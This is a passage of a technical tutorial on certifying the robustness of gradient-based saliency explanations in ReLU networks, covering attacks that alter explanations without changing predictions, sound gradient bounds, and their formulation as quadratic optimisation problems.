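# Certifying the robustness of explanations by bounding input gradients

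## What is an input-gradient explanation, and why bound it?

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the fields of a loan application, into a score for each possible answer. The calculation can involve millions of multiplications, and reading through them gives a person little idea of why one answer scored highest. Explanation methods assign each input feature a number meant to show how much it mattered for a particular output. One of the earliest and simplest methods uses the input gradient, the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to each feature. A large derivative means that a small change in that feature would change the output a lot.

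Two inputs that look identical to a person, and that the network classifies identically, can have very different gradients. A gradient-range certificate is a proof that each derivative stays between computed limits for every input in a chosen set.

### The forward pass and the backward pass

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies a simple function, the activation function σ, to each number that results. Starting from z₀ = x, the input, layer k computes

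uₖ = Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ, then zₖ = σ(uₖ).

Each component of zₖ is the value of one neuron. The most common activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(u, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is "on" when its input u is positive and "off" otherwise. Running all the layers in order is called the forward pass.

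The backward pass applies the chain rule in the opposite direction. It begins at the last layer with g, the derivative of the explained quantity with respect to that layer's values, and works back to the input:

gₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀ (σ′(uₖ) ⊙ gₖ),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. The final vector, g₀, is the input gradient. The numbers σ′(uₖ) are the activation slopes. For a ReLU the slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. (At exactly u = 0 the derivative does not exist, and software usually takes 0.) So in a ReLU network the input affects the gradient of a score only by switching neurons on and off.

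A network with two inputs and four hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand. The first hidden layer computes a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The second computes ReLU(a₁ − a₂) and ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), and the output f is the sum of those two values. We call the slopes in layer 1 p₁ and p₂, and the slopes in layer 2 s₁ and s₂. At the input (1, 0.1), the forward pass goes as follows.

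| Neuron | Input to the ReLU | Value at (1, 0.1) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | x₁ + x₂ | 1.1 | p₁ = 1 |
| Layer 1, second | x₁ − x₂ | 0.9 | p₂ = 1 |
| Layer 2, first | a₁ − a₂ | 0.2 | s₁ = 1 |
| Layer 2, second | a₁ + a₂ − 1 | 1.0 | s₂ = 1 |

All four neurons are on, and f = 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2. For the backward pass, a₁ feeds both neurons of layer 2 with weight +1, so the derivative of f with respect to a₁ is s₁ + s₂ = 2. The value a₂ feeds the first with weight −1 and the second with weight +1, which gives s₂ − s₁ = 0. One more step back reaches the inputs:

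∂f/∂x₁ = p₁(s₁ + s₂) + p₂(s₂ − s₁) = 2 + 0 = 2,

∂f/∂x₂ = p₁(s₁ + s₂) − p₂(s₂ − s₁) = 2 − 0 = 2.

The gradient is (2, 2). As a check, raising x₂ from 0.1 to 0.11 raises the output from 1.2 to 1.22.

### Reading the gradient as an explanation

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this vector to make an image called a saliency map. They started with a linear score, w·x + b, where the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nonlinear, but its first-order Taylor expansion around an image is linear, and the weights of that expansion are the input gradient. The map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the channels for a colour image. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most.

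They expected such pixels to lie on the object itself, and they had some evidence for this. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, boxes they derived from saliency maps had a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winner's error was 29.9%, but the winner's system learned from object locations and theirs only from image labels. Saliency maps are still among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers, according to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026).

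Computing an input gradient requires choosing which quantity to differentiate. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score rather than the probability that the network's final softmax step computes from all the scores. They justified this choice when describing a companion technique that generates a typical image of a class, noting that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) defines its method for a general loss function, the quantity that training minimises, and treats the class score as one option.

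Using the gradient of the loss instead of the score changes the numbers. Suppose f is the score for "yes" in a yes-or-no classifier with the usual logistic loss, −log(1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ)). At f = 1.2 the probability of "yes" is about 0.77, and the gradient of the loss is −0.23 times the gradient of f, or roughly (−0.46, −0.46), so the two features still tie. While every neuron keeps its state, the gradient of the score is constant, but the size of the loss gradient still varies because it depends on the network's confidence.

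The gradient can change abruptly when a neuron switches on or off. If x₂ in the example moves from 0.1 to −0.1, then a₁ = 0.9 and a₂ = 1.1, so the first neuron of layer 2 receives −0.2 and switches off. With s₁ = 0, the formulas above give a gradient of (2, 0) instead of (2, 2), so x₂, which had tied for most important, now has no importance. The output has only moved from 1.2 to 1.0. A much smaller step changes the gradient just as much. At x₂ = 0.001 and x₂ = −0.001 the outputs are 1.002 and 1.000, and the gradients are again (2, 2) and (2, 0). Near this input the network is the function f = 2x₁ − 1 + ReLU(2x₂), which is continuous but has a crease along the line x₂ = 0. Every ReLU network of practical interest has creases like this. Between them the score is a linear function of the input and its gradient is constant, so the gradient can change only by jumping at a crease.

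### Attacks that change the explanation and keep the prediction

An attacker can deliberately search for creases, where the gradient changes abruptly. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for the perturbation that changes the explanation most without changing the predicted label or altering any pixel by more than a set amount. They approximated the solution by taking repeated small steps that increased the change in the explanation. Computing these steps requires the derivative of the gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so they used a copy of the network with a smooth activation function (softplus) and then used the resulting images to attack the original.

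They tried this on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, and every label stayed the same. Even random noise changed the explanations substantially, though directed attacks were far more effective. When they randomly shifted each pixel by plus or minus 8 units, the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by choosing the false explanation in advance. They perturbed each image to minimise the distance between its explanation and an arbitrary target map, plus a penalty for changing the network's output. An image of a dog could be given the explanation map of a cat. They ran the attack on the image classifier VGG-16, using 100 randomly selected images for each of six explanation methods. No classification changed,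 and the median change in the output vector was of the order of 0.001.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the network is fragile, not the gradient as an explanation method, because the saliency map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the perturbed one. This seems right, and it is obvious in the small example, where (2, 2) and (2, 0) are both correct derivatives. A better way of computing the gradient would therefore not help. It is more useful to know how much the gradient varies over the inputs that a user would regard as the same.

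The problem persists. The attack in *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) takes a single step and needs no access to the network's weights. It takes an image from the class that the network ranked second and blends that image's most salient pixels faintly into the original. With a blending weight of 3% and the top tenth of those pixels, the attack changed the saliency map of a vision transformer (ViT-B16) by about 50% and the network's confidence by 0.75 percentage points. Comparable random noise changed the map by about 24%. On ResNet-18, an older convolutional network, the attack changed the map by 49% and noise alone changed it by 40%, so the attack's design added rather little to the existing fragility.

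Explanations that don't use gradients can have the same weakness. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) redirected the heatmaps of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, while its predictions remained stable. Those heatmaps show similarity between image patches and words, so bounds on an input gradient would not apply to them.

Making the prediction robust is apparently not enough to make its explanation robust. Bhusal and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples, inputs altered to cause errors, which is a standard way to stabilise predictions. The saliency maps held up better against random noise on the input, but relative to how little the output changed, they became less stable on all three datasets tested. Pesce and colleagues likewise found that the transformer's predictions were harder to disturb than ResNet-18's, but its explanations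 were easier to disturb.

Some people may have a motive to attack an explanation. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of credit scoring in a place where the law requires lenders to explain decisions. An applicant could alter an input so that the decision appears to rest on a forbidden feature, or a lender could alter the model to hide its use of one. The problem matters even without an attacker. If ordinary noise changes which pixels are most salient, a doctor may learn very little from the map of a single scan.

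### What a test cannot show

Researchers have proposed many defences, mostly changes to training that flatten the network's curvature, and usually test them by running an attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) is a careful recent example. Its sensitivity score measures how far an attack can turn the direction of the gradient, on a scale from 0 to about 2, with a deduction for any change in the output. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.61 on average, and the paper's preferred training method lowered this to 0.10.

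That is a real improvement, but the 0.10 is only the worst case that a search found, and a better search might find a worse one. Wicker and colleagues note that attackers have repeatedly adapted to defences for predictions and got round them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) say in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* that empirical defences for explanations can help but lack theoretical guarantees. Ruling out every attack requires a proven upper bound on the worst case.

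A proof of robustness covers a specified set of inputs, called the perturbation set. This is usually a box, which contains every input whose features each lie within ε of their original values xᵢ. The half-width ε can differ between features, so for a loan application the stated income could vary a little while the applicant's age stays fixed. Boxes are convenient because each feature varies independently of the others, and because Ghorbani and colleagues, among many others, already limit attacks in this way. They are also crude, because a box around a photograph contains many noise patterns that no camera would produce, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.

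In the example, a box of half-width 0.05 around (1, 0.1) contains no crease, so all four neurons stay on and the gradient is (2, 2) throughout. With half-width 0.2, x₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.3 and the box crosses the crease at x₂ = 0. The derivative with respect to x₁ is still 2 everywhere in the box, but the derivative with respect to x₂ is 2 on one side of the crease and 0 on the other. The gradient range for x₂ is therefore the interval from 0 to 2.

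One can see this directly in a network with two inputs and four neurons, but for a large network a method has to compute limits, and it may not find the tightest ones. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the standard terms. A verification method is sound if every property it verifies holds, and complete if it verifies every property that holds. Suppose a method returns 1 and 3 as limits on the derivative with respect to x₁ in the wider box. These limits are sound because the true value, 2, lies between them. But they cannot prove that the derivative stays above 1.5, which it does, so the method is not complete. Limits of 0.5 and 2 for x₂ would be unsound because they exclude 0, a value the derivative takes. Loose limits still give a guarantee, though a weaker one than possible, whereas unsound limits give none. So when a sound but incomplete method fails to certify an input, the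 failure does not show that an attack exists.

For the older problem of bounding a network's output, *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) states that the computation required by complete methods grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. *E-Globe* (2026) attributes their poor scaling to the NP-completeness of exact verification, which means no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Incomplete methods scale further, but *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) reports that their bounds can become too loose to use on larger models. Wicker and colleagues' bounds on gradients are sound but not complete, and computing them takes about as much computation as four forward passes through the network.

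## What exactly does the certificate state?

Limits on each derivative become a guarantee about an explanation once someone decides how much variation is acceptable. Wicker and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, set the tolerance feature by feature. Take an input x, a perturbation set T around it, the quantity L to differentiate (a loss or a class score) and a number δᵢ for each feature i. The explanation is δ-input-robust if, for every i,

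max over T of ∂L/∂xᵢ − min over T of ∂L/∂xᵢ ≤ δᵢ.

The certificate states that the gradient range of feature i is at most δᵢ wide. Because δ is a vector, a lender could require a narrow range for an applicant's gender and accept a wide one for income. Any explanation of a ReLU network's score passes if δ is large enough, so the values of δ mean little unless the size of the gradient is also given. A parallel definition keeps the input fixed and varies the network's weights.

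The definition does not require the predicted class to stay the same, although *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) includes that constraint in the attacker's problem. Without the constraint, a certificate covers more inputs than it needs to, and it can fail because of an input whose changed label would have revealed the attack.

In the worked example, a half-width of 0.4 around (1, 0.1) lets x₁ run from 0.6 to 1.4 and x₂ from −0.3 to 0.5. Then x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.3 and x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.1, so both neurons of layer 1 stay on. That makes a₁ − a₂ equal to 2x₂ and a₁ + a₂ − 1 equal to 2x₁ − 1, and throughout the box

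f = ReLU(2x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ − 1).

Since 2x₁ − 1 is at least 0.2, the derivative with respect to x₁ is always 2. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 0 when x₂ is negative and 2 when it is positive. The exact gradient ranges are therefore [2, 2] and [0, 2], and the smallest δ that works is (0, 2). The score stays between 0.2 and 2.8. If a positive score means "yes", all points in the box get that answer, so a condition on the label would exclude none of them.

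If we differentiate the logistic loss instead of the score, the gradient is multiplied by −1/(1 + eᶠ), which varies from about −0.45 to −0.06 over this box. The gradient ranges become roughly [−0.90, −0.11] and [−0.90, 0], and δ becomes (0.79, 0.90).

### The box of reachable explanations

The gradient ranges of all n features together define a box in the space of explanations, which contains every vector whose i-th component lies in the i-th range. Wicker and colleagues call this box the reachable set of explanations, which is slightly inaccurate. The box contains every gradient that an input in T produces, but it usually also contains vectors that no input in T produces, because two derivatives may reach their extremes at different inputs.

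The box formed by the gradient bounds can contain explanations that no input produces. For example, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has gradient (1, 1) when it is on and (0, 0) when it is off. Each partial derivative is therefore bounded by [0, 1], and the box is a square. The square contains (1, 0), which attributes the output entirely to x₁, although no input has that gradient.

Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, give a smoother-looking example: the function that returns the Euclidean length of its input. Its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the origin. The smallest box containing all those gradients is [−1, 1]ⁿ, whose corners have length √n. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784, so the corners have length 28.

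The extra vectors do not affect soundness, because anything true of every vector in the box is true of every gradient. The same holds for a larger box built from computed limits, so the tests that follow work with either box.

### Ruling out an attack

Suppose first that an attacker has no particular false explanation in mind and just wants to move the gradient far from the original, v. Wicker and colleagues measure the change by its mean squared error and count the attack as successful if this reaches a threshold τ. To rule it out, one needs the vector in the box that is farthest from v. The squared error has a separate term for each feature, so each coordinate can move on its own, and the square of a distance is largest at one end of an interval. Writing vᵢᴸ and vᵢᵁ for the lower and upper limits, the farthest vector c has

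cᵢ = vᵢᴸ if vᵢ − vᵢᴸ > vᵢᵁ − vᵢ, and cᵢ = vᵢᵁ otherwise.

If the mean of (cᵢ − vᵢ)² is below τ, no attack within T succeeds.

The formula printed in the paper mistakenly compares the upper limit with itself, so it always returns the upper limit. Applied literally to the worked example, it would give c = (2, 2), which is the original gradient, and certify that the explanation never changes. The correct rule gives c = (2, 0) and a mean squared change of (0 + 4)/2 = 2. A threshold of 3 is therefore safe, but a threshold of 2 is not, because every input in the box with a negative x₂ reaches it.

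With the looser limits [1, 3] for x₁ and [0, 2] for x₂, the computed worst mean squared change would be (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. That is still enough to certify the threshold of 3, but not thresholds between 2 and 2.5, which are also safe.

If δᵢ is the exact width of the range, then vᵢ lies inside the range, and the farther endpoint is between δᵢ/2 and δᵢ from vᵢ. The worst mean squared change over the box is therefore between one quarter of the mean of δᵢ² and the mean itself.

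In a targeted attack, the attacker has chosen a false explanation t and succeeds by bringing the gradient within τ of it. The defender now needs the vector in the box nearest to t, and finds it by clipping. Wherever tᵢ lies inside the range, keep it; wherever it lies outside, replace it with the nearer limit. If the mean squared distance between t and its clipped version exceeds τ, the attack is impossible. For handwritten digits, Wicker and colleagues used twenty targets, each a 5-by-5 block of ones near a corner of the image, and set τ to 0.04 by visual inspection. (Whether such a number means anything to a user is a separate question.)

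In the worked example, an attacker might want the explanation (0, 2), which puts all the importance on x₂. Clipping this target gives (2, 2), which is a mean squared distance of 2 from the target, so an attacker who has to get within 1.9 cannot succeed anywhere in the box.

The extra vectors weaken this test. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with the target (1, 0), the target lies in the box, so clipping leaves it unchanged and the distance is 0. The test then certifies nothing at any threshold, even though the neuron's two gradients, (1, 1) and (0, 0), are both 0.5 away from the target. Knowing each gradient range exactly doesn't help, because the box still includes vectors whose two derivatives differ, while the neuron's are always equal.

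### Direction and ranking

People who look at a saliency map mostly notice which features stand out, and mean squared error is a poor measure of whether two maps highlight the same features. Chen and colleagues compare two altered saliency maps of one image with the original. The map with the lower mean squared error shares only 36% of the original's 50 most salient pixels, while the other shares 92%.

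Cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients, not their sizes. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) shows how to derive a lower bound on it from a bound on Euclidean distance. If the perturbed gradient stays within distance T of v, and T is no larger than ‖v‖, then the cosine is at least √(1 − T²/‖v‖²). In the worked example, T = 2 and ‖v‖² = 8, so the cosine is at least about 0.71. The angle is therefore at most 45 degrees, which is the angle between (2, 2) and (2, 0).

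Wang and Kong compute T by assuming that the explanation changes linearly near the input. On some networks, as many as 6.2% of attacked explanations moved farther than their T. Computing T from the box avoids this assumption. It also seems safer than the cosine test in Wicker and colleagues' appendix. That test omits the squares from the norms and, for targeted attacks, bounds the smallest similarity to the target when it should bound the largest.

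The box allows a more direct test of how features rank. On two financial datasets, Wicker and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it made the derivative for gender one of the five largest in magnitude. Let mᵢ be the smallest magnitude the box allows for derivative i, which is 0 if [vᵢᴸ, vᵢᵁ] contains 0 and otherwise the smaller of |vᵢᴸ| and |vᵢᵁ|. Let Mᵢ be the larger of |vᵢᴸ| and |vᵢᵁ|. If mᵢ > Mⱼ, feature i outranks feature j at every input in T.

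The top k features stay the same if each of them outranks every feature outside the group. Chen and colleagues point out that only these k(n − k) pairs matter, since reordering features within the top k doesn't change which features are in it. With a box, it is enough to check that the smallest mᵢ inside the group exceeds the largest Mⱼ outside it, without comparing every pair. Showing that gender stays out of the top five requires even less. It is enough that some five features have smallest sizes exceeding gender's largest size, regardless of how the other features are ordered.

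In the worked example, m₁ = 2 and M₂ = 2, so x₂ never outranks x₁, though the two can tie, as they do at the original input. If we use the loss instead of the score, m₁ is 0.11 and M₂ is 0.90, and the test no longer proves that x₂ never outranks x₁. The loss and the score still give the same true ranking at any given input, because the loss gradient is a rescaled score gradient. For ranking features in a yes-or-no classifier, it is therefore better to certify the score.

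Ranking tests can also fail to certify a correct ranking when derivatives vary together. The gradient of ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) is (2, 1) or (0, 0), so x₁ never ranks below x₂, but the test fails because m₁ = 0 and M₂ = 1. Chen and colleagues work with the gap between two derivatives. Bounding that gap directly would certify the ranking here, since the gap is always 1 or 0, but doing so requires a method that can bound differences of derivatives as well as the derivatives themselves.

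### What the definition means at a crease

The maximum and minimum in the definition are taken over every input in T, including inputs where the derivative does not exist, such as those with x₂ = 0 in the example. The usual remedy is the Clarke Jacobian, which assigns a set of gradients to each input. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) describes this set informally as the convex hull of the gradients at nearby differentiable points. More precisely, the set contains every limit that the gradients can tend to as differentiable points approach the input, along with all weighted averages of those limits.

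For a ReLU at 0, the limits are 0 and 1, so the set is the interval [0, 1]. For f at (1, 0), the gradient tends to (2, 2) from above the crease and to (2, 0) from below. The Clarke Jacobian is therefore the segment of vectors (2, t) with t between 0 and 2, which happens to equal the reachable box at half-width 0.4.

Including these sets rarely changes a gradient range, because an average of nearby derivatives cannot fall outside their range. *LipBaB* (2021) uses a related fact to ignore creases when computing a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. Ignoring creases can give the wrong gradient range when one runs exactly along a face of the box. For example, with a half-width of 0.1 around (1, 0.1), x₂ runs from 0 to 0.2. The gradient is (2, 2) wherever it exists in the box, so ignoring the crease gives δ = (0, 0). The Clarke Jacobian on the face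 x₂ = 0 also includes (2, 0), a limit of gradients from outside the box, so including it gives δ = (0, 2). Jordan and Dimakis avoid the ambiguity by working with open sets, which exclude their boundary.

A user, however, sees the value the software returns. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX use a slope of zero at a kink by convention, though any value in [0, 1] would be defensible, as Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) note in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*. On the face x₂ = 0, this convention gives (2, 0), so the more cautious δ is correct there.

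Rounding produces exact zeros fairly often, so the slope chosen there can matter in practice. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers and checked whether replacing the slope 0 by 1 changed any gradient on the MNIST digits. It did for 40% of the weight sets at 32-bit precision, the default in these libraries, and for none at 64-bit precision. They measured gradients with respect to weights, so the 40% figure doesn't carry over directly to explanations.

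The gradient that software returns where a ReLU's input is zero can even lie outside the Clarke Jacobian. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its derivative is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) gives another example, 2ReLU(x) − ⅓ReLU(−x), where the Clarke set at 0 is [⅓, 2] and the software returns 0. A certificate that covered only the Clarke Jacobian could therefore be correct about the function but not hold for the explanation the software displays.

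These cases are unusual. Jordan and Dimakis prove that for almost every choice of weights, the chain rule gives exactly the Clarke Jacobian, provided that each ReLU slope at 0 may take any value in [0, 1]. For the remaining networks, Zhou and colleagues cite the weaker result that the chain rule's answers and their weighted averages form a set that contains the Clarke Jacobian but may be larger.

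Either way, bounding every value that the chain rule can give is safe. For the identity function above, letting the two slopes vary independently gives 2 − s₁ − s₂, which ranges from 0 to 2 and so includes both the true derivative and PyTorch's. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) do this in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*. They give each neuron a slope of 0 or 1, or anything in between at the kink, and compute a lower and an upper limit for each derivative over the whole box.

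## Why does the chain rule turn the problem into a quadratic one?

Bounds on a gradient are harder to compute than bounds on a score because the forward and backward passes multiply different things. In the forward pass, uₖ = Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ multiplies activations, which vary over the perturbation set, by fixed weights, so this step is linear. The only nonlinear operation is the ReLU, which acts on one number at a time.

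In the backward pass, gₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀ(σ′(uₖ) ⊙ gₖ), the weights are still fixed, but the slope σ′(uₖ) depends on the input, and usually so does gₖ, the gradient from the later layers. Each neuron therefore contributes a product of two varying numbers, known as a bilinear term. Standard methods for bounding a network's output with linear functions handle neither these terms nor the derivative of the activation function. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends these methods to obtain the gradient bounds needed to prove that controlled systems stay within safe states.

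Bilinear terms make the optimisation non-convex. Along the line s = p, the product ps of two slopes equals p², which curves upwards, while along the line s = 1 − p it equals p − p², which curves downwards. A search that climbs from a starting point can therefore stop at a local maximum below the global one, and that value is not a sound upper bound.

### Multiplying out the chain rule

In the worked example, the gradient with respect to a₁ and a₂ is (s₁ + s₂, s₂ − s₁), which is linear in the slopes. One step further back, multiplying out gives

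∂f/∂x₁ = p₁(s₁ + s₂) + p₂(s₂ − s₁) = p₁s₁ + p₁s₂ + p₂s₂ − p₂s₁.

Each of the four terms corresponds to one path from x₁ to the output and is the product of the weights and slopes along that path. With K hidden layers, every path passes through K hidden neurons, so the derivative is a polynomial of degree K in the slopes. The number of terms also grows quickly with depth, from 10,000 per feature with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each to a million with three.

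Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, used this multiplied-out form. Their polynomial has degree K + 1 because it includes one more variable per feature to measure the size of the whole gradient. One way they reduced the degree was to add variables. For two hidden layers, they added one for every product of a first-layer slope and a second-layer slope, which makes the objective quadratic. This technique works for any polynomial, but Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, point out that two layers of 100 neurons would need 10,000 extra variables and as many constraints, too many for the semidefinite solvers they considered.

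It is cheaper not to multiply out at all. Write dₖ for the vector of slopes σ′(uₖ), and split each backward step in two:

hₖ = dₖ ⊙ gₖ, then gₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀhₖ.

If we treat each hₖ and gₖ as a separate variable, the first equation contains one product per neuron and the second is linear, so no expression has a degree above two, however deep the network is. Two hidden layers of 100 neurons each give 200 products. When the explained quantity is a score, the 100 products in the last hidden layer are linear because g is fixed there.

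*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) and *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) write the backward pass in the same alternating steps. Both papers study corrupted training data, where the weights vary after the first update, so the forward pass too contains products of varying weights and varying activations. The forward pass has no such products when only the input varies.

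### Writing the ReLU and its slope as quadratic constraints

The slopes are not independent variables, since the input determines all of them. To state the problem exactly, one has to describe the forward pass too, and the ReLU is not a polynomial. It can still be described by polynomial equations and inequalities. As the textbook *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) puts it, z = ReLU(u) exactly when

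z(z − u) = 0, z ≥ u and z ≥ 0.

The equation requires z to be either 0 or u, and the inequalities pick the larger of the two. Chen, Magron and colleagues added a similar description of the slope d:

d(d − 1) = 0 and (d − ½)u ≥ 0.

The equation restricts d to 0 or 1. The inequality then makes d equal 1 when u is positive and 0 when u is negative, and it allows either value when u = 0.

The gradient range for feature i then runs from the smallest to the largest value that the i-th component of g₀ can take under the following constraints, which apply component by component.

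| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x̄ − ε ≤ x ≤ x̄ + ε, z₀ = x | The input lies in the box around x̄ |
| uₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ | Linear part of layer k |
| zₖ(zₖ − uₖ) = 0, zₖ ≥ uₖ, zₖ ≥ 0 | ReLU |
| dₖ(dₖ − 1) = 0, (dₖ − ½)uₖ ≥ 0 | Activation slope |
| hₖ = dₖ ⊙ gₖ, gₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀhₖ | Backward pass |
| g_K = c | Fixed output weights of the explained score |

This is a non-convex quadratically constrained problem. Certifying an image with 784 pixels requires solving 1,568 of these problems, one maximum and one minimum for each pixel, which differ only in their objective. Sosnin and colleagues describe computing such extremes exactly as NP-hard in general. They bound derivatives with respect to weights rather than inputs, but the backward pass is the same.

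If the explained quantity is a loss, the last row changes because g_K then depends on the score. The derivative of the logistic loss contains an exponential, which no finite set of polynomial constraints describes exactly. Lorenz and colleagues use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf) with label y = ±1, whose derivative with respect to f is either −y or 0. An on-off variable can represent this derivative exactly, but this adds one more varying factor to the backward pass.

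At a kink, the slope constraints allow only 0 and 1, whereas the Clarke Jacobian also contains averages. This doesn't change the range of the gradient, because each derivative is linear in each slope separately. At any given input, its largest and smallest values therefore occur with every free slope at 0 or 1. Layers that take a maximum need more care. Chen, Magron and colleagues give the example of max(x, x), which equals x and so has derivative 1. If a program assigns both arguments a derivative of 0 whenever they tie, the chain rule returns 0 for every x. Solving the quadratic problem exactly would then certify an incorrect bound.

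### One hidden layer

An earlier and simpler version of the problem comes from research on predictions. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, wanted to prove that no perturbation in a box could make a classifier err. Let f be the margin by which a wrong class outscores the correct one, so that an attack succeeds when f becomes positive. Moving from x to another point x̃ in the box changes f by the integral of its gradient along the line between them. Since no feature moves by more than ε,

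f(x̃) ≤ f(x) + ε · max ‖∇f‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the components, and the maximum is over the whole box.

The derivation is for networks with one hidden layer of m neurons, f(x) = vᵀσ(Wx). Here v is the vector of output weights, although the previous section used v for the original gradient. The bound follows in three steps.

1. The chain rule gives ∇f = Wᵀdiag(v)s, where s = σ′(Wx) is the vector of slopes and diag(v) is the matrix with v on its diagonal. The input affects this expression only through s.
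2. Every slope lies between 0 and 1, so s can range over the whole box [0, 1]ᵐ. This may include slopes that no input produces, which can only make the bound larger.
3. For any vector y, ‖y‖₁ is the largest value of tᵀy when each component of t lies between −1 and 1. The best t has +1 where y is positive and −1 where it is negative.

For a network with n input features, the result is

max ‖∇f‖₁ ≤ max tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s over s in [0, 1]ᵐ and t in [−1, 1]ⁿ.

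The right-hand side does not depend on x, so one calculation gives a bound for every input. But the bound cannot get tighter when the box is small unless we first fix the slopes of neurons that stay on or off throughout the box.

Removing the second layer of the worked example and adding a₁ and a₂ gives a network of this kind, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) in W and v = (1, 1). Its gradient is (p₁ + p₂, p₁ − p₂). The sum of absolute values, |p₁ + p₂| + |p₁ − p₂|, is twice the larger slope, so the joint bound is 2. Bounding the coordinates separately gives 2 for the first and 1 for the second, a total of 3. No pair of slopes reaches both limits, because the first requires both neurons to be on and the second requires exactly one to be on.

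The joint bound gives a tighter limit on the output than the separate bounds. At (1, 0.1), this smaller network outputs 2. For a half-width of 0.6, the joint bound limits the output to 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2, which the network reaches when x₁ = 1.6. The separate bounds only limit it to 3.8.

The same program can bound the change in an explanation if one subtracts the original gradient before taking absolute values. At (1, 0.1) that gradient is (2, 0), and the total change is |p₁ + p₂ − 2| + |p₁ − p₂|. The joint maximum is again 2, and the separate maxima again add up to 3.

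A single component needs no t. With one hidden layer it is

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ vⱼ sⱼ,

which is linear in the slopes. To find its maximum over free slopes, switch on the neurons whose coefficient Wⱼᵢvⱼ is positive and switch off the rest. For the minimum, do the opposite. This gives [0, 2] for x₁ and [−1, 1] for x₂ with no quadratic optimisation.

Solving this easy problem exactly still doesn't give the exact gradient range, because letting the slopes vary freely loses precision even when it creates no bilinear terms. In the box of half-width 0.6, x₁ is always positive, so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ cannot both be negative. At least one neuron is therefore on, and the true range of the gradient with respect to x₁ is [1, 2].

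In a deeper network, the score's derivative with respect to an input feature is linear in the slopes if every path from that feature to the output passes through at most one uncertain neuron. In the full worked example at half-width 0.4, both layer-1 neurons stay on, so the two derivatives reduce to 2s₂ and 2s₁.

### The likeness to MAXCUT

Raghunathan and colleagues noticed that their problem resembles MAXCUT, the well-known problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. In a triangle, for example, the best division cuts two of the three edges. Suppose each point i has a number yᵢ, equal to +1 in one group and −1 in the other. An edge between points i and j then adds (1 − yᵢyⱼ)/2 to the count, which is 1 if the edge runs between groups and 0 if it does not. The number of edges cut is the sum of these terms, so it is a quadratic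 function of the signs.

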